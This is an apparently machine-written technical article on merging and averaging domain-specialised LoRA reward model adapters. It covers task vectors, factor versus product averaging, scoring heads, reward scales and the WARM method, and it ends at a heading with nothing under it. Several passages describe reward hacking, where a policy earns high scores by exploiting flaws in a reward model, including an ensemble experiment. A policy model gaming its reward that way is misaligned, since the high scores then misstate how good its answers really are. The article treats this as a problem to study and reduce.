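# Merging and interpolating domain-specialised reward model adapters

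## Reward models, LoRA adapters and task vectors

Merging reward model adapters combines several specialised scorers of text into one. A reward model is a language model modified to give a prompt and an answer a single score, meant to reflect how highly people would rate the answer. Developers can specialise such a model for medicine, code or one customer's rules by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, while leaving the large base model unchanged. They can then average several adapters or add them together. It is not obvious whether the combined model will still score well in any of those domains, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

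### What a reward model does and how developers train it

Reward models have two main uses. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model under training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second use demands more of the reward model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) explains that the policy drifts away from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and can end up exploiting flaws in the scores without giving better answers.

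A reward model usually consists of a language model that already follows instructions and a single linear layer, called the scoring head, on top of its internal features. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses Gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, as the base. Its scoring head turns 2,048 features into one number, so it has only 2,048 weights.

The training data are preference pairs: a prompt x, an answer that a labeller chose and an answer that the labeller rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that the first answer wins:

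P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary and can differ between reward models trained separately. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) deals with this by using the same reward model whenever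 it compares policies.

The standard test is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen answer scores at least as high as the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%. The ceiling is often well below 100% because labellers disagree. Ramé and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 72.6% among the labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Accuracy also varies with the test set. *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (Namgoong, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports one reward model, trained on five datasets at once, that reached 99.8% on one of them, 63.6% on another and 49.9% on a third. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and how a comparison model scored on it.

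*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) makes the task harder by giving the reward model one good answer and three bad ones in most domains, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. The top-ranked model scored 98.4% at telling on-topic answers from off-topic ones but 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as a ban on using a certain letter. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark average correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling. Benchmark scores were much less closely related to results in reinforcement learning. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, and some high scorers did badly because they descended from a different base model than the policy. Most experiments on merging report accuracy alone, so they are better evidence about best-of-N sampling than about reinforcement learning.

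### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model for every domain leaves a team with one full-size copy per domain. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), avoids this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains only an update, which it forces into the form of a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a d_out × d_in matrix, B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64, and α is a constant that scales the update. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base at the first training step.

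The Gemma-2b reward model described above has adapters of rank 64. For a square matrix of width 2,048, each adapter has 2 × 64 × 2,048 = 262,144 trained weights instead of 4,194,304, one sixteenth as many. For a given rank, the reduction grows with the width of the model. In GPT-3, whose width is 12,288, an adapter of rank 4 has 98,304 weights for a square matrix of about 151 million weights. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies.

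After training, an engineer can add the product BA to W and store the result as an ordinary matrix. The model then runs as fast as the original, and subtracting BA restores W. Methods for merging fully fine-tuned models therefore also work for adapters, provided they are applied to the product BA and not to B and A separately.

A reward adapter is a LoRA adapter that turns a frozen base model into a reward model for one domain or objective. It normally comes with a scoring head, which developers train in full because it is small and the base language model has no equivalent.

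### Why teams have many adapters and may want one model

Practical constraints lead developers to train a separate adapter for each domain. A single reward model for all domains may fit some of them badly, as Namgoong and colleagues point out, and has to be retrained whenever data from a new domain arrive. Training another adapter is quicker, and in their experiments with small DeBERTa text encoders, one pass over the smallest domain's data took 216 seconds. Preference data also arrive at different times and from different people, because labels in a specialised field need specialists to write them. *DogeRM* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the cost of this labelling as its reason for exploring merging. Medicine is one field where preference data are hard to collect. According to *ProMedical* (2026), general preference methods struggle there with agreement between annotators and with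 feedback too coarse to capture clinical distinctions.

Serving different customers can also require more models. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026), which is about answer-generating models, not reward models, starts from the problem that each customer may want a different subset of safety policies enforced. Ten policies allow 1,023 non-empty subsets, too many to train a model for each.

Specialising helps, at least for judges, the language models that evaluate an answer by writing a verdict instead of outputting a score from a scoring head. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) trained separate LoRA adapters on Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, for six yes-or-no criteria, including hallucination, criminality and correctness. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled answers raised the average macro-F₁, an accuracy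 measure that gives both verdicts equal weight, from 74.5 to 87.9. The best of the much larger commercial models in the comparison reached 78.6 when prompted without any training on the task.

Adapters already solve the storage problem, so saving storage is a weak reason to merge these specialists. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) puts the memory for one base model with six classifier adapters at about a sixth of that for six full models. The difficulty is choosing which adapter should score each answer. A router, a separate model that makes this choice, needs its own training and can choose wrongly, and Namgoong and colleagues found that switching adapters slowed scoring. Running every adapter and averaging the scores (score ensembling) needs no router but takes one forward pass per adapter. A merged model takes a single forward pass and avoids the choice of adapter. It might also suit a request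 that spans two domains, such as code for calculating a drug dose.

The other attraction of merging is privacy, because it works on weights and does not require the original training data, as Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) stress in their survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond*. A hospital and a bank could each contribute an adapter without showing each other their records. The main alternative, joint training, trains one model on all the specialists' data, so someone has to pool it. This is no obstacle when one team owns all the data. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026), for example, trained five LoRA reward models on 35,000 preference pairs each, from five simulated environments, and then trained a sixth on all 175,000.

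### Task vectors and the three basic merges

The arithmetic of merging is easiest to follow through the task vector, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights it started from:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ₀

Here θ is the vector of all the model's weights, and θ₀ is the shared starting point. Adding the task vector τ to θ₀, scaled by the merge coefficient λ, gives θ₀ + λτ. This is the fine-tuned model at λ = 1 and the base model at λ = 0, while a negative λ moves the model away from the task. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector needs no subtraction because it is the update (α/r)BA in every adapted matrix and zero everywhere else.

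Three formulas cover most of the experiments on merging. The first is interpolation between two models:

θ = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

Lin and colleagues interpolated between the weights of a general reward model, A, and a language model trained on mathematics or code, B. If both models started from θ₀, the merged weights can be written with task vectors as θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ_A + λτ_B. This form appears in *USA* (2026), which is about merging language agents from different domains. The two coefficients sum to 1, so increasing one reduces the other.

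The second is the plain average of k specialists:

θ = (1/k)(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ)

The third is the scaled sum of their task vectors, the main operation of task arithmetic:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₖ)

The average is the scaled sum with λ = 1/k. Writing each τᵢ as θᵢ − θ₀ gives θ₀ + (1/k)(θ₁ + … + θₖ) − θ₀, and the two θ₀ terms cancel to leave the average. Setting λ = 1 gives the full sum, which adds each specialist's change at its original strength.

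A single weight might be 0.50 in the base model, 0.58 in a medical specialist and 0.47 in a coding specialist, so the task vectors hold +0.08 and −0.03. Averaging the two specialists gives 0.525, and adding both task vectors to the base gives 0.55. Both results are above 0.50 because the medical specialist's increase outweighs the coding specialist's decrease, which is lost. Such losses across millions of weights are one source of interference, the loss of one specialist's skill caused by adding another specialist's weights.

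A small λ can weaken the specialists' skills, while a large one can move the model too far from its starting point. With ten specialists, averaging sets λ to 1/10, which may be too small to preserve any of the skills. The full sum, with λ = 1, keeps all of each task vector but moves the model further from its starting point than any specialist is. If k task vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, their sum is √k times as long as each vector and their average is 1/√k times as long. Ilharco and colleagues found that the task vectors in their image models were nearly at right angles, and they chose λ by testing values on held-out data. Each specialist can also have its own coefficient. *ACLArena* (2026) notes that coefficients that sum to 1 produce a weighted average of the models, while dropping that condition lets a developer amplify a specialist whose skill comes out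 too weak.

In early experiments, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on eight image classification tasks. Merges of two tasks kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. Yang and colleagues, however, call the performance of the basic merging formulas unsatisfactory most of the time, especially when tasks interfere. Later methods such as TIES and DARE prune the task vectors before adding them. The CLIP experiments also don't cover reward models, which have a newly added head. Ilharco and colleagues studied only models that gain no new parameters in fine-tuning and left merging models with new heads to future work.

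### What a merged reward model has to preserve

*WARM* and *Rewarded soups* are easy to confuse, and Alexandre Ramé is first author of both, but they average different kinds of model. *WARM* (Ramé and colleagues) averages reward models to produce one reward model, which scores answers. *Rewarded soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) keeps the reward models separate, uses reinforcement learning to train one policy on each reward, and averages the policies to produce one that writes answers. *WARM* does not test merging specialists, because its reward models were all trained on the same preference data, with different settings and in a different order.

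Few experiments have directly tested merging reward adapters from different domains. Much of the relevant evidence comes from fully fine-tuned reward models, judge models and adapters for other tasks, and how confidently it can be applied to reward adapters varies. One question is whether the merged model keeps each specialist's accuracy in its own domain. If a general model scores 70% on medical pairs, the medical specialist 80% and the merged model 77%, the merged model has kept 7 of the specialist's 10 points of gain, or 70%.

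The other question is whether the merged model keeps the general model's judgement outside the specialists' domains. A merge can fail here even if it passes every domain test, because narrow training can change a reward model's preferences well outside the subject it was trained on. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 medical pairs. It preferred the harmful answer in 99% of medical test pairs, and also in 97% of legal pairs and 83% of financial ones, although the training pairs covered neither law nor finance. Merging an adapter with this kind of fault would carry the fault into the merged model, and an accuracy test confined to the other specialists' domains could miss it.

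## What is averaged: adapter updates, scoring heads and reward scales

Averaging the same two reward adapters can produce different models. Each adapter stores two matrices for every adapted layer and comes with a scoring head and its own reward scale, and there is more than one way to average each of these. Some methods weaken the specialists even when their skills do not conflict.

### Averaging updates or averaging factors

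The merging formulas for task vectors apply to complete updates, meaning the products BA. With weight λ on the first of two adapters, the merged update is

(α/r)[λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂]

Adapter files store B and A separately, so it is tempting to average the stored matrices and multiply them afterwards. Zangooei and colleagues, who merged judge adapters, write out what this produces:

(α/r)[λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)]

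At λ = 0.5, each specialist's update has a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5. The formula also contains two cross terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. In an adapter, A picks out directions in a layer's input and B sets what the layer adds to its output in response. A cross term therefore pairs the inputs one specialist learned to detect with the outputs the other learned to produce, a combination that neither training run used. Zangooei and colleagues avoided the problem by adding each adapter to the base model and then interpolating the resulting weights.

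A 2×2 example with rank 1 shows the difference between averaging updates and averaging their factors. Let B₁ be the column (1, 0) and A₁ the row (1, 0), so the first update, B₁A₁, is diag(1, 0). Let B₂ be the column (0, 1) and A₂ the row (0, 1), so the second is diag(0, 1). The average of the two updates is diag(0.5, 0.5). Averaging the factors gives (0.5, 0.5) for both B and A, and their product has 0.25 in every entry. The diagonal entries are half the intended size, and the off-diagonal entries come entirely from the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁.

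Factor averaging can even erase an adapter. The pairs (B, A) and (−B, −A) have the same product, so they change the model in the same way, but averaging their factors gives zero. More generally, for any invertible r × r matrix R, the factors BR and R⁻¹A also have the product BA. The result of factor averaging therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of factors, while the average of the products does not.

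Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, propose a remedy for this cancellation. Their method splits each update into two sets of directions and a small core matrix, rotates the directions to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible, and then averages the parts. The rotation leaves each adapter's update unchanged. On Qwen3-8B, merging three answer-generating adapters with this method raised the average reasoning score by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single adapter and more than any other merging method in the comparison. The rotation removes the arbitrary orientation, but the method still multiplies averaged factors, which leaves cross terms in the merged update.

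Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, derive an exact formula for the gap between the two operations. For two adapters with equal weights it reduces to

factor average = product average − (α/4r)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The gap disappears if the adapters share A or B. A team could therefore fix one random A for all its specialists, train only B, and then average the factors without error. The formula also implies that factor averaging should introduce little error for two checkpoints from late in the same training run, because their factors have had little time to diverge.

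Negative coefficients, which should subtract a skill, fail altogether. Shen and colleagues point out that applying −1 to both factors of an adapter cancels the signs, so the merge adds the update it was supposed to remove.

### Lost scale and cross terms

Factor averaging shrinks the updates and adds cross terms, and it is easy to mistake one effect for the other. *Mostly Reading* (2026) describes such a case. The experimenters trained 150 question-answering adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a single encyclopedia article, and merged up to 32 of them. In the first runs, merges across subject areas kept 82% of the specialists' score with four articles and 62% with 32. A scaling error caused this loss, which had looked like an effect of merging factors. The code divided both factors by the number of adapters N, which cut each adapter's own update to 1/N² of its trained size, or 1/1,024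 for 32 adapters.

Dividing each summed factor by √N instead restores the intended weight of 1/N. Merges of four or more adapters then kept 95% to 101% of the specialists' score, even with the cross terms still present. Averaging the products at the same rank changed the result by at most 3.5 percentage points, so scale accounted for the whole decline.

| What the merge averages | Weight of each adapter's own update | Weight of each cross term | Result in the 2×2 example |
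|---|---|---|---|
| Products BA | 1/N | No cross terms | 0.5 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |
| Factors, each sum divided by N | 1/N² | 1/N² | 0.25 in every entry |
| Factors, each sum divided by √N | 1/N | 1/N | 0.5 in every entry |

The square-root version is widespread because PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, uses it. According to *Task-Aware LoRA Adapter Composition via Similarity Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), PEFT's "linear" merge multiplies both factors of each adapter by the square root of the product of the adapter's weight and scaling factor. This option gives the right scale but also includes all the cross terms.

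*Mostly Reading* is weak evidence that cross terms are harmless. Its test questions came with the article in the prompt, and an adapter trained on an unrelated article achieved about four fifths of the specialists' improvement, so the test could hardly detect damage to what is specific to one adapter. The paper also cites experiments on eight vision tasks in which cross terms reduced performance by about ten points. It suggests that cross terms do less harm when the adapters are similar, though the experimenters did not test this. If this is right, merging a medical reward adapter with a coding one is riskier than merging two trained on similar medical data.

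### Exact merging by rank concatenation

An exact merge does not require adding the adapters to the base model. Stacking the A matrices on top of one another and placing the weighted B matrices side by side produces a single larger adapter:

A = [A₁; A₂]  B = [λB₁, (1 − λ)B₂]

Multiplying these block matrices gives λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂, with no cross terms, because each B multiplies only its own A. The weights are applied to only one of the two factors. In the 2×2 example, B becomes diag(0.5, 0.5), A becomes the identity matrix, and their product is the correct average.

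The only error in such a merge is rounding. *Open Vision Banana* (2026), a paper on image-model adapters, reports a maximum difference of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ between the merge and the weighted sum of its parents in three layers. However, the scaling constant α has to rise in proportion to the rank r. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, joined two rank-64 adapters into one of rank 128 and raised α from 128 to 256 to keep α/r at 2. Leaving α at 128 would have halved the merged update.

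Rank concatenation makes the merged adapter grow with every specialist. For a square matrix of width 2,048, sixteen adapters of rank 64 together have as many weights as the full matrix. At that point the adapter format saves no space, and it is simpler to add the merged update to the base weights.

A team that needs a small adapter can compress the average. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute the mean update and then use a singular value decomposition to find the closest matrix of the original rank. The compression drops the weakest directions, which can belong mostly to one specialist. Weighting the 2×2 example 0.6 to 0.4 gives diag(0.6, 0.4), and the best rank-1 approximation is diag(0.6, 0), which contains nothing of the second adapter. In the article experiments of *Mostly Reading*, compression to rank 8 lowered performance by at most 3.4 percentage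 points, even though with 32 adapters the eight remaining directions held only 38% of the average update's squared size. That result comes from the same easy test as the finding on cross terms.

### Factor averaging in practice

Factor averaging is still used despite its flaws, and some of the merges work. For each of two preference reward models, Ban and colleagues fine-tuned the text-to-image model FLUX.2 with reinforcement learning under two reward recipes, then averaged the two resulting adapters. They merged the first pair by exact rank concatenation. The parent adapters won 64.2% and 63.5% of comparisons with the base model, and the merge won 66.0%. They merged the second pair by factor averaging, and the win rate rose from 58.1% and 57.1% for the parents to 62.6% for the merge. The factor-averaged merge gained more, but the two pairs had different parents, so the results can't be used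 to rank the two methods.

In a direct comparison by Shen and colleagues, exact merging had a modest advantage over averaging adapter factors on two of three tasks. Their main experiments averaged the factors of 16 to 29 text-generating adapters, each trained on a different reward, with coefficients fitted to one simulated user's choices. As a control, they kept the coefficients and switched to exact merging. Among the comparisons with a clear verdict, the simulated users preferred the exact merge 57.5% of the time for image captions, 53.0% for stories and 49.8% (confidence interval 41.6% to 58.6%) for radiology summaries.

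Neither study merged reward adapters. Since the exact merge takes almost no extra compute, a developer has little reason to choose factor averaging. These results are more useful for interpreting other experiments. If a merge performs badly and the write-up does not specify the merge operation, the cause may be lost scale rather than interference between skills.

### Merging the scoring heads

A reward model's score is the dot product w·h of its scoring head w and the model's internal features h. Suppose, as a simplification, that merging two adapters gives the average of their features. If the merge also averages the heads, the score becomes

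¼(w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + w₁·h₂ + w₂·h₁)

The last two terms apply each head to features from the other specialist, and they can reverse a judgement on which both specialists agree. For an invented example with two features, let w₁ be (1, 0) and w₂ be (0, 1), so the averaged head is (0.5, 0.5).

| Answer | Features h₁ | Features h₂ | Specialist 1's score | Specialist 2's score | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
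| P | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both specialists score P above Q, but the merged model scores Q higher. Specialist 1's head gives its second feature no weight, so training did not penalise high values of that feature for poor answers. The averaged head does give the feature weight, so those values now affect the score.

A shared head prevents these cross terms. If w₁ and w₂ are the same vector w, the merged score is ½(w·h₁ + w·h₂), the average of the two specialists' scores. Ramé and colleagues come close to this in *WARM*. They first train only the head on the features of the unmodified language model (linear probing), then start every reward model from that head. They say a randomly initialised head would distort the features during fine-tuning and make the models harder to average. Fine-tuning also updates the heads, so they can still drift apart.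 Freezing the shared head would rule out the cross terms but leave all further learning to the adapter.

A common starting head w₀ also gives each head a task vector, wᵢ − w₀, so the heads can be merged with the same formula as the rest of the model. But the specialists' owners have to agree on the starting head before training. A hospital and a bank, for example, could both start from a head fitted to public preference data. This does not help with existing adapters that each have their own randomly initialised head.

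For those, one option is to keep only one head, say w₁. The merged score is then ½(w₁·h₁ + w₁·h₂), which no longer includes specialist 2's own score, w₂·h₂. In the example, keeping w₁ still gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 2. Keeping one head makes more sense when only one of the models has a scoring head, as in DogeRM, which merges a general reward model with an ordinary language model. It is also fairly safe when the two heads point in nearly the same direction, which a developer can check by computing their cosine similarity. Keeping both heads and averaging their outputs does not help, because on the same merged features it gives exactly the same score as the averaged head.

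Zangooei and colleagues merged adapters for judges, which have no scoring head, so their results are evidence about merging adapter updates but not scoring heads.

### Reward scales

Even with correctly merged updates and a shared head, one specialist can dominate because its scores are more spread out. Bradley-Terry training also doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt, so a reward model could add 5 to the scores of all answers to one question and subtract 3 from those of another without changing its loss. These constants don't affect how the merged model ranks answers to the same prompt, as in best-of-N sampling, but they can distort comparisons across prompts, such as when a developer discards every answer that scores below zero.

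The spread of the scores affects the loss, but it reflects more than the quality of the answers, including label noise. If labellers pick the better answer of a certain kind of pair 95% of the time, the loss is lowest at a margin of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. If they do so 70% of the time, the lowest-loss margin is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A specialist trained on the cleaner labels would have margins more than three times as wide, even if both specialists ranked every pair correctly.

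Training length also affects the reward scale. Once a model ranks its training pairs correctly, further training can still lower the loss by widening the margins. The loss falls from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.0003 at a margin of 8. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured on trained adapters, but they show why two specialists with the same accuracy can have very different scales. Pairwise accuracy does not reveal the difference, since multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged.

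In another invented example, the medical and coding specialists score two answers, A and B, to a request for code that calculates a drug dose. The medical specialist gives A 1.2 and B 0.4, and the coding specialist gives A −1 and B 2. The average scores are 0.1 for A and 1.2 for B, so B wins. But if the typical margin between two answers is 0.5 for the medical specialist and 4 for the coding specialist, the medical margin of 0.8 is larger than usual and the coding margin of 3 is smaller than usual. Dividing each margin by its typical size gives 1.6 in favour of A and 0.75 in favour of B, so A wins.

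The danger is greatest when a specialist scores answers from outside its domain. Ramé and colleagues warn that reward models can become poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data and give more extreme scores. The coding specialist might then score two answers to a medical question far apart because the question is unfamiliar.

### Normalisation and its limits

The usual correction is to standardise each reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Shen and colleagues estimate both figures on a separate dataset before they combine rewards. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a language model trained with two rewards, one confined to values between 0 and 1 and the other on a scale that depends on vocabulary size. When the researchers normalised only the sum of the rewards, accuracy fell, and the second reward's influence on the training updates was about ten times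 as large as the first's. They instead normalised each reward separately, within the group of answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the group's mean also removes the free constant for that prompt.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) points out that replacing scores with ranks discards the size of the differences, and that rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 is sensitive to outliers. For example, rescaling turns scores of 0, 1, 2 and 20 into 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 1, which leaves the first three almost tied. When all the answers in a group are about equally good, standardising within the group divides by a tiny standard deviation, which inflates meaningless differences.

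All of these methods need separate scores, but a merged model outputs only one. A developer therefore has to correct the scales before merging, using one fixed constant per specialist. Dividing each specialist's head by its typical margin corrects that specialist's scale exactly when it is used alone, but if the constants differ, the heads are no longer the same and the cross terms return. A developer can instead keep the shared head and choose merge coefficients in inverse proportion to the typical margins, which in the example gives 8/9 for the medical update and 1/9 for the coding update. This corrects the scales only approximately, because scores do not change in proportion to the weights, and a coefficient of 1/9 may be too small to preserve much of the coding skill.

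The normalising constant also depends on the data used to estimate it. A coding specialist may have a typical margin of 4 on code and 1 on medical questions, and no single divisor suits both. Equal spread is also not always the right goal. If a specialist's margins are wide because its labellers rarely disagreed, the width is informative, and standardising gives a specialist trained on noisy labels the same influence. The most direct way to choose between the raw and normalised scales is to test both on held-out preference pairs that span both domains and on which the specialists disagree.

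## Averaging weights compared with averaging scores

The natural baseline for a merged reward model is a score ensemble of the same models. An ensemble combines only the models' output scores, so one specialist's weights cannot interfere with another's. How closely the merged model matches the ensemble's scores depends on how far apart the models are and how much they learned in common.

Researchers have tested score ensembles as a defence against reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests ensembles trained on clean preference labels and on labels with 25% noise. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In one of its experiments, a policy trained on the average score of several small reward models reached an evaluation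 reward of 1.50, which fell to 0.04 when the experimenters halved the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

In January 2024, Ramé and colleagues published *WARM*, the first full study of averaging reward models' weights instead of their scores.

### The WARM recipe

WARM stands for weight averaged reward models. The experiments used fully fine-tuned reward models, not LoRA adapters, and the task was to rank summaries of Reddit posts. The reward models came from PaLM-XXS, a small Google language model. A much larger model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels in place of people. The recipe has four steps:

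1. Fine-tune the language model on good summaries, and start every reward model from this one training run. Some can start from its last checkpoint and others from slightly earlier ones.
2. Give every reward model a copy of the same linearly probed scoring head.
3. Train several reward models on the same preference pairs, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and the dropout rate (the share of activations that training switches off at random).
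4. Average all the weights equally: θ_WARM = (1/M)(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M).

Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy and averaged the best M. They measured accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries from a different set of language models than the training summaries, to test the reward models on unfamiliar text. Using the same pairs for ranking and testing slightly inflates the reported accuracy, but the later policy experiments use other measures.

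The runs have to differ for averaging to help. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run brought smaller gains than averaging separate runs, because late checkpoints are too alike to correct each other's errors and early ones are not accurate enough. But if the runs differ too much, the averaged model may not work at all.

### Linear mode connectivity

Nothing about neural networks in general guarantees that the average of two good models is a good model. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, in which case averaging mixes unrelated units. WARM relies on linear mode connectivity, the finding that accuracy does not dip on the straight line between two fine-tuned models that share a pretrained start. For pairwise accuracy on a given test set, Ramé and colleagues state it as an inequality that holds for every λ between 0 and 1:

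Acc((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)Acc(θ₁) + λAcc(θ₂)

If one model scores 76% and the other 74%, averaging their weights should give a model that scores at least 75%. This pattern has been observed in fine-tuned models but not proved. It fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. The usual explanation is that pretraining puts the model in a broad region of low loss, and fine-tuning runs are too short to move it out.

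The inequality held for the pairs of reward models that Ramé and colleagues examined, and the merged models were usually more accurate than either original model. But the gains were small, with all accuracies in the main comparisons between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

LoRA adapters trained on the same frozen base model also share a pretrained start, but even if the inequality holds for them, it guarantees little when the models are specialists. Suppose a general model scores 70% on medical pairs, a medical specialist 80% and a coding specialist 68%. The inequality then guarantees that averaging the two specialists' weights gives a score of at least 74%, so the merged model might keep only 40% of the medical specialist's gain. If the merge includes three coding-like specialists instead of one, the bound falls to 71%, one point above the general model. Linear mode connectivity is strongly reassuring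 when all the models are good at the same task, as WARM's were, but for specialists it rules out only a collapse, and the merged model could still lose most of what they learned.

### Why nearby models behave like a score ensemble

A Taylor expansion shows when an averaged model should give the same scores as an ensemble. Let θ̄ be the average of k models' weights, and let δᵢ be the difference between model i and this average, so that θᵢ = θ̄ + δᵢ. For a fixed prompt and answer, model i's score is approximately

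r(θᵢ) ≈ r(θ̄) + g·δᵢ + ½δᵢᵀHδᵢ

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at θ̄. The differences δᵢ sum to zero by construction, so the gradient terms cancel in the average score:

(1/k)Σr(θᵢ) ≈ r(θ̄) + (1/2k)ΣδᵢᵀHδᵢ

The left side is the ensemble's score, and r(θ̄) is the merged model's score. The gap between them depends on the squared distances from the average, so it shrinks quickly as the models get closer together.

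A simple example is a model with only two weights, whose score is their product. The models (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) both score 0.99, while the model with their average weights, (1, 1), scores 1, a gap of 0.01. The models (2, 0) and (0, 2) are ten times as far from (1, 1) and both score 0, so the gap is 1, a hundred times as large.

When the approximation holds, weight averaging has the main advantage of an ensemble, which is that it partly cancels the errors specific to each training run. Ramé and colleagues found that the accuracy curves of merged models and ensembles nearly coincided on the unfamiliar summaries.

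Adapters for different domains are less likely to be close enough for averaging their weights to approximate averaging their scores. Their training data push them in different directions, and LoRA does not keep updates small. Its low rank limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix can change, but not how far it changes.

### Why weight averaging suppresses rare features

The curves did not coincide exactly, because merged models were slightly more accurate than ensembles on unfamiliar text. The gradient terms cannot explain this difference. Ramé and colleagues propose an explanation based on a two-layer toy reward model, in which the first layer detects features of the input and the second, a scoring head, weights them.

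Let fⱼ be 1 if a training run learned to detect feature j and 0 if it did not. The head gives weight only to features that the first layer detects, so its weight on feature j is also fⱼ. The feature's influence on the score is therefore proportional to fⱼ × fⱼ, which equals fⱼ because fⱼ is either 0 or 1.

Now suppose that m out of M runs learned the feature. Averaging their scores gives it an influence of m/M. Averaging their weights multiplies its strength in the first layer by m/M and its weight in the head by m/M, so its influence is (m/M)². As the number of runs grows, m/M approaches p, the probability that a run learns the feature. The two combined scores then approach

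score ensembling: y Σ pⱼ|zⱼ|²

weight averaging: y Σ pⱼ²|zⱼ|²

Here y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and |zⱼ|² is the strength of feature j in the input. Averaging scores gives a feature that 90% of runs learn nine times the influence of an equally strong feature that 10% learn, and averaging weights gives it 81 times the influence. Weight averaging squares the ratio for the same reason that factor averaging loses scale.

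The derivation rests on several simplifying assumptions:

- The features are at right angles to one another, so the head's weight on one feature does not respond to another.
- Every input contains all the features, each pointing towards the correct label, with little noise.
- A run learns a feature completely or not at all, and whether it does so is independent of the other runs.
- The head is the best possible one for the features that the run learned, which presupposes unlimited training data.
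- The network has two layers. With L layers, the weight-averaging coefficient becomes pᴸ, which penalises rare features even more.

The result is useful if the rare features are mostly noise. A reward model can fit a mislabelled pair by relying on an incidental detail of the text, such as an unusual word, and separate runs will tend to rely on different details. Features that reflect a summary's real quality should appear in nearly every run.

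### The test with swapped labels

To test this, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, trained new reward models and compared weight averaging with score ensembling on four sets of pairs. On training pairs with swapped labels, the merged models matched the wrong labels less often than the ensembles did, so they had memorised less of the noise. The merged models were also slightly less accurate on correctly labelled training pairs. They were as accurate as the ensembles or slightly more so on familiar held-out pairs, and more accurate on the unfamiliar summaries.

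The toy model predicts this pattern, but the differences are modest. For one pair of reward models, accuracy on the unfamiliar summaries was about 71% with either method, and weight averaging was ahead by less than a percentage point. The experiment measured only accuracy, not which features each run had learned. Any method that smooths the reward model a little could produce a similar pattern.

Averaging does not remove errors that all the runs share. Ramé and colleagues give the example of reward models that all favour long summaries. In the toy model, such a feature has p = 1, so squaring p leaves it unchanged. Merging should therefore reduce the effect of random labelling mistakes, but not of a habit common to most labellers.

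### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning
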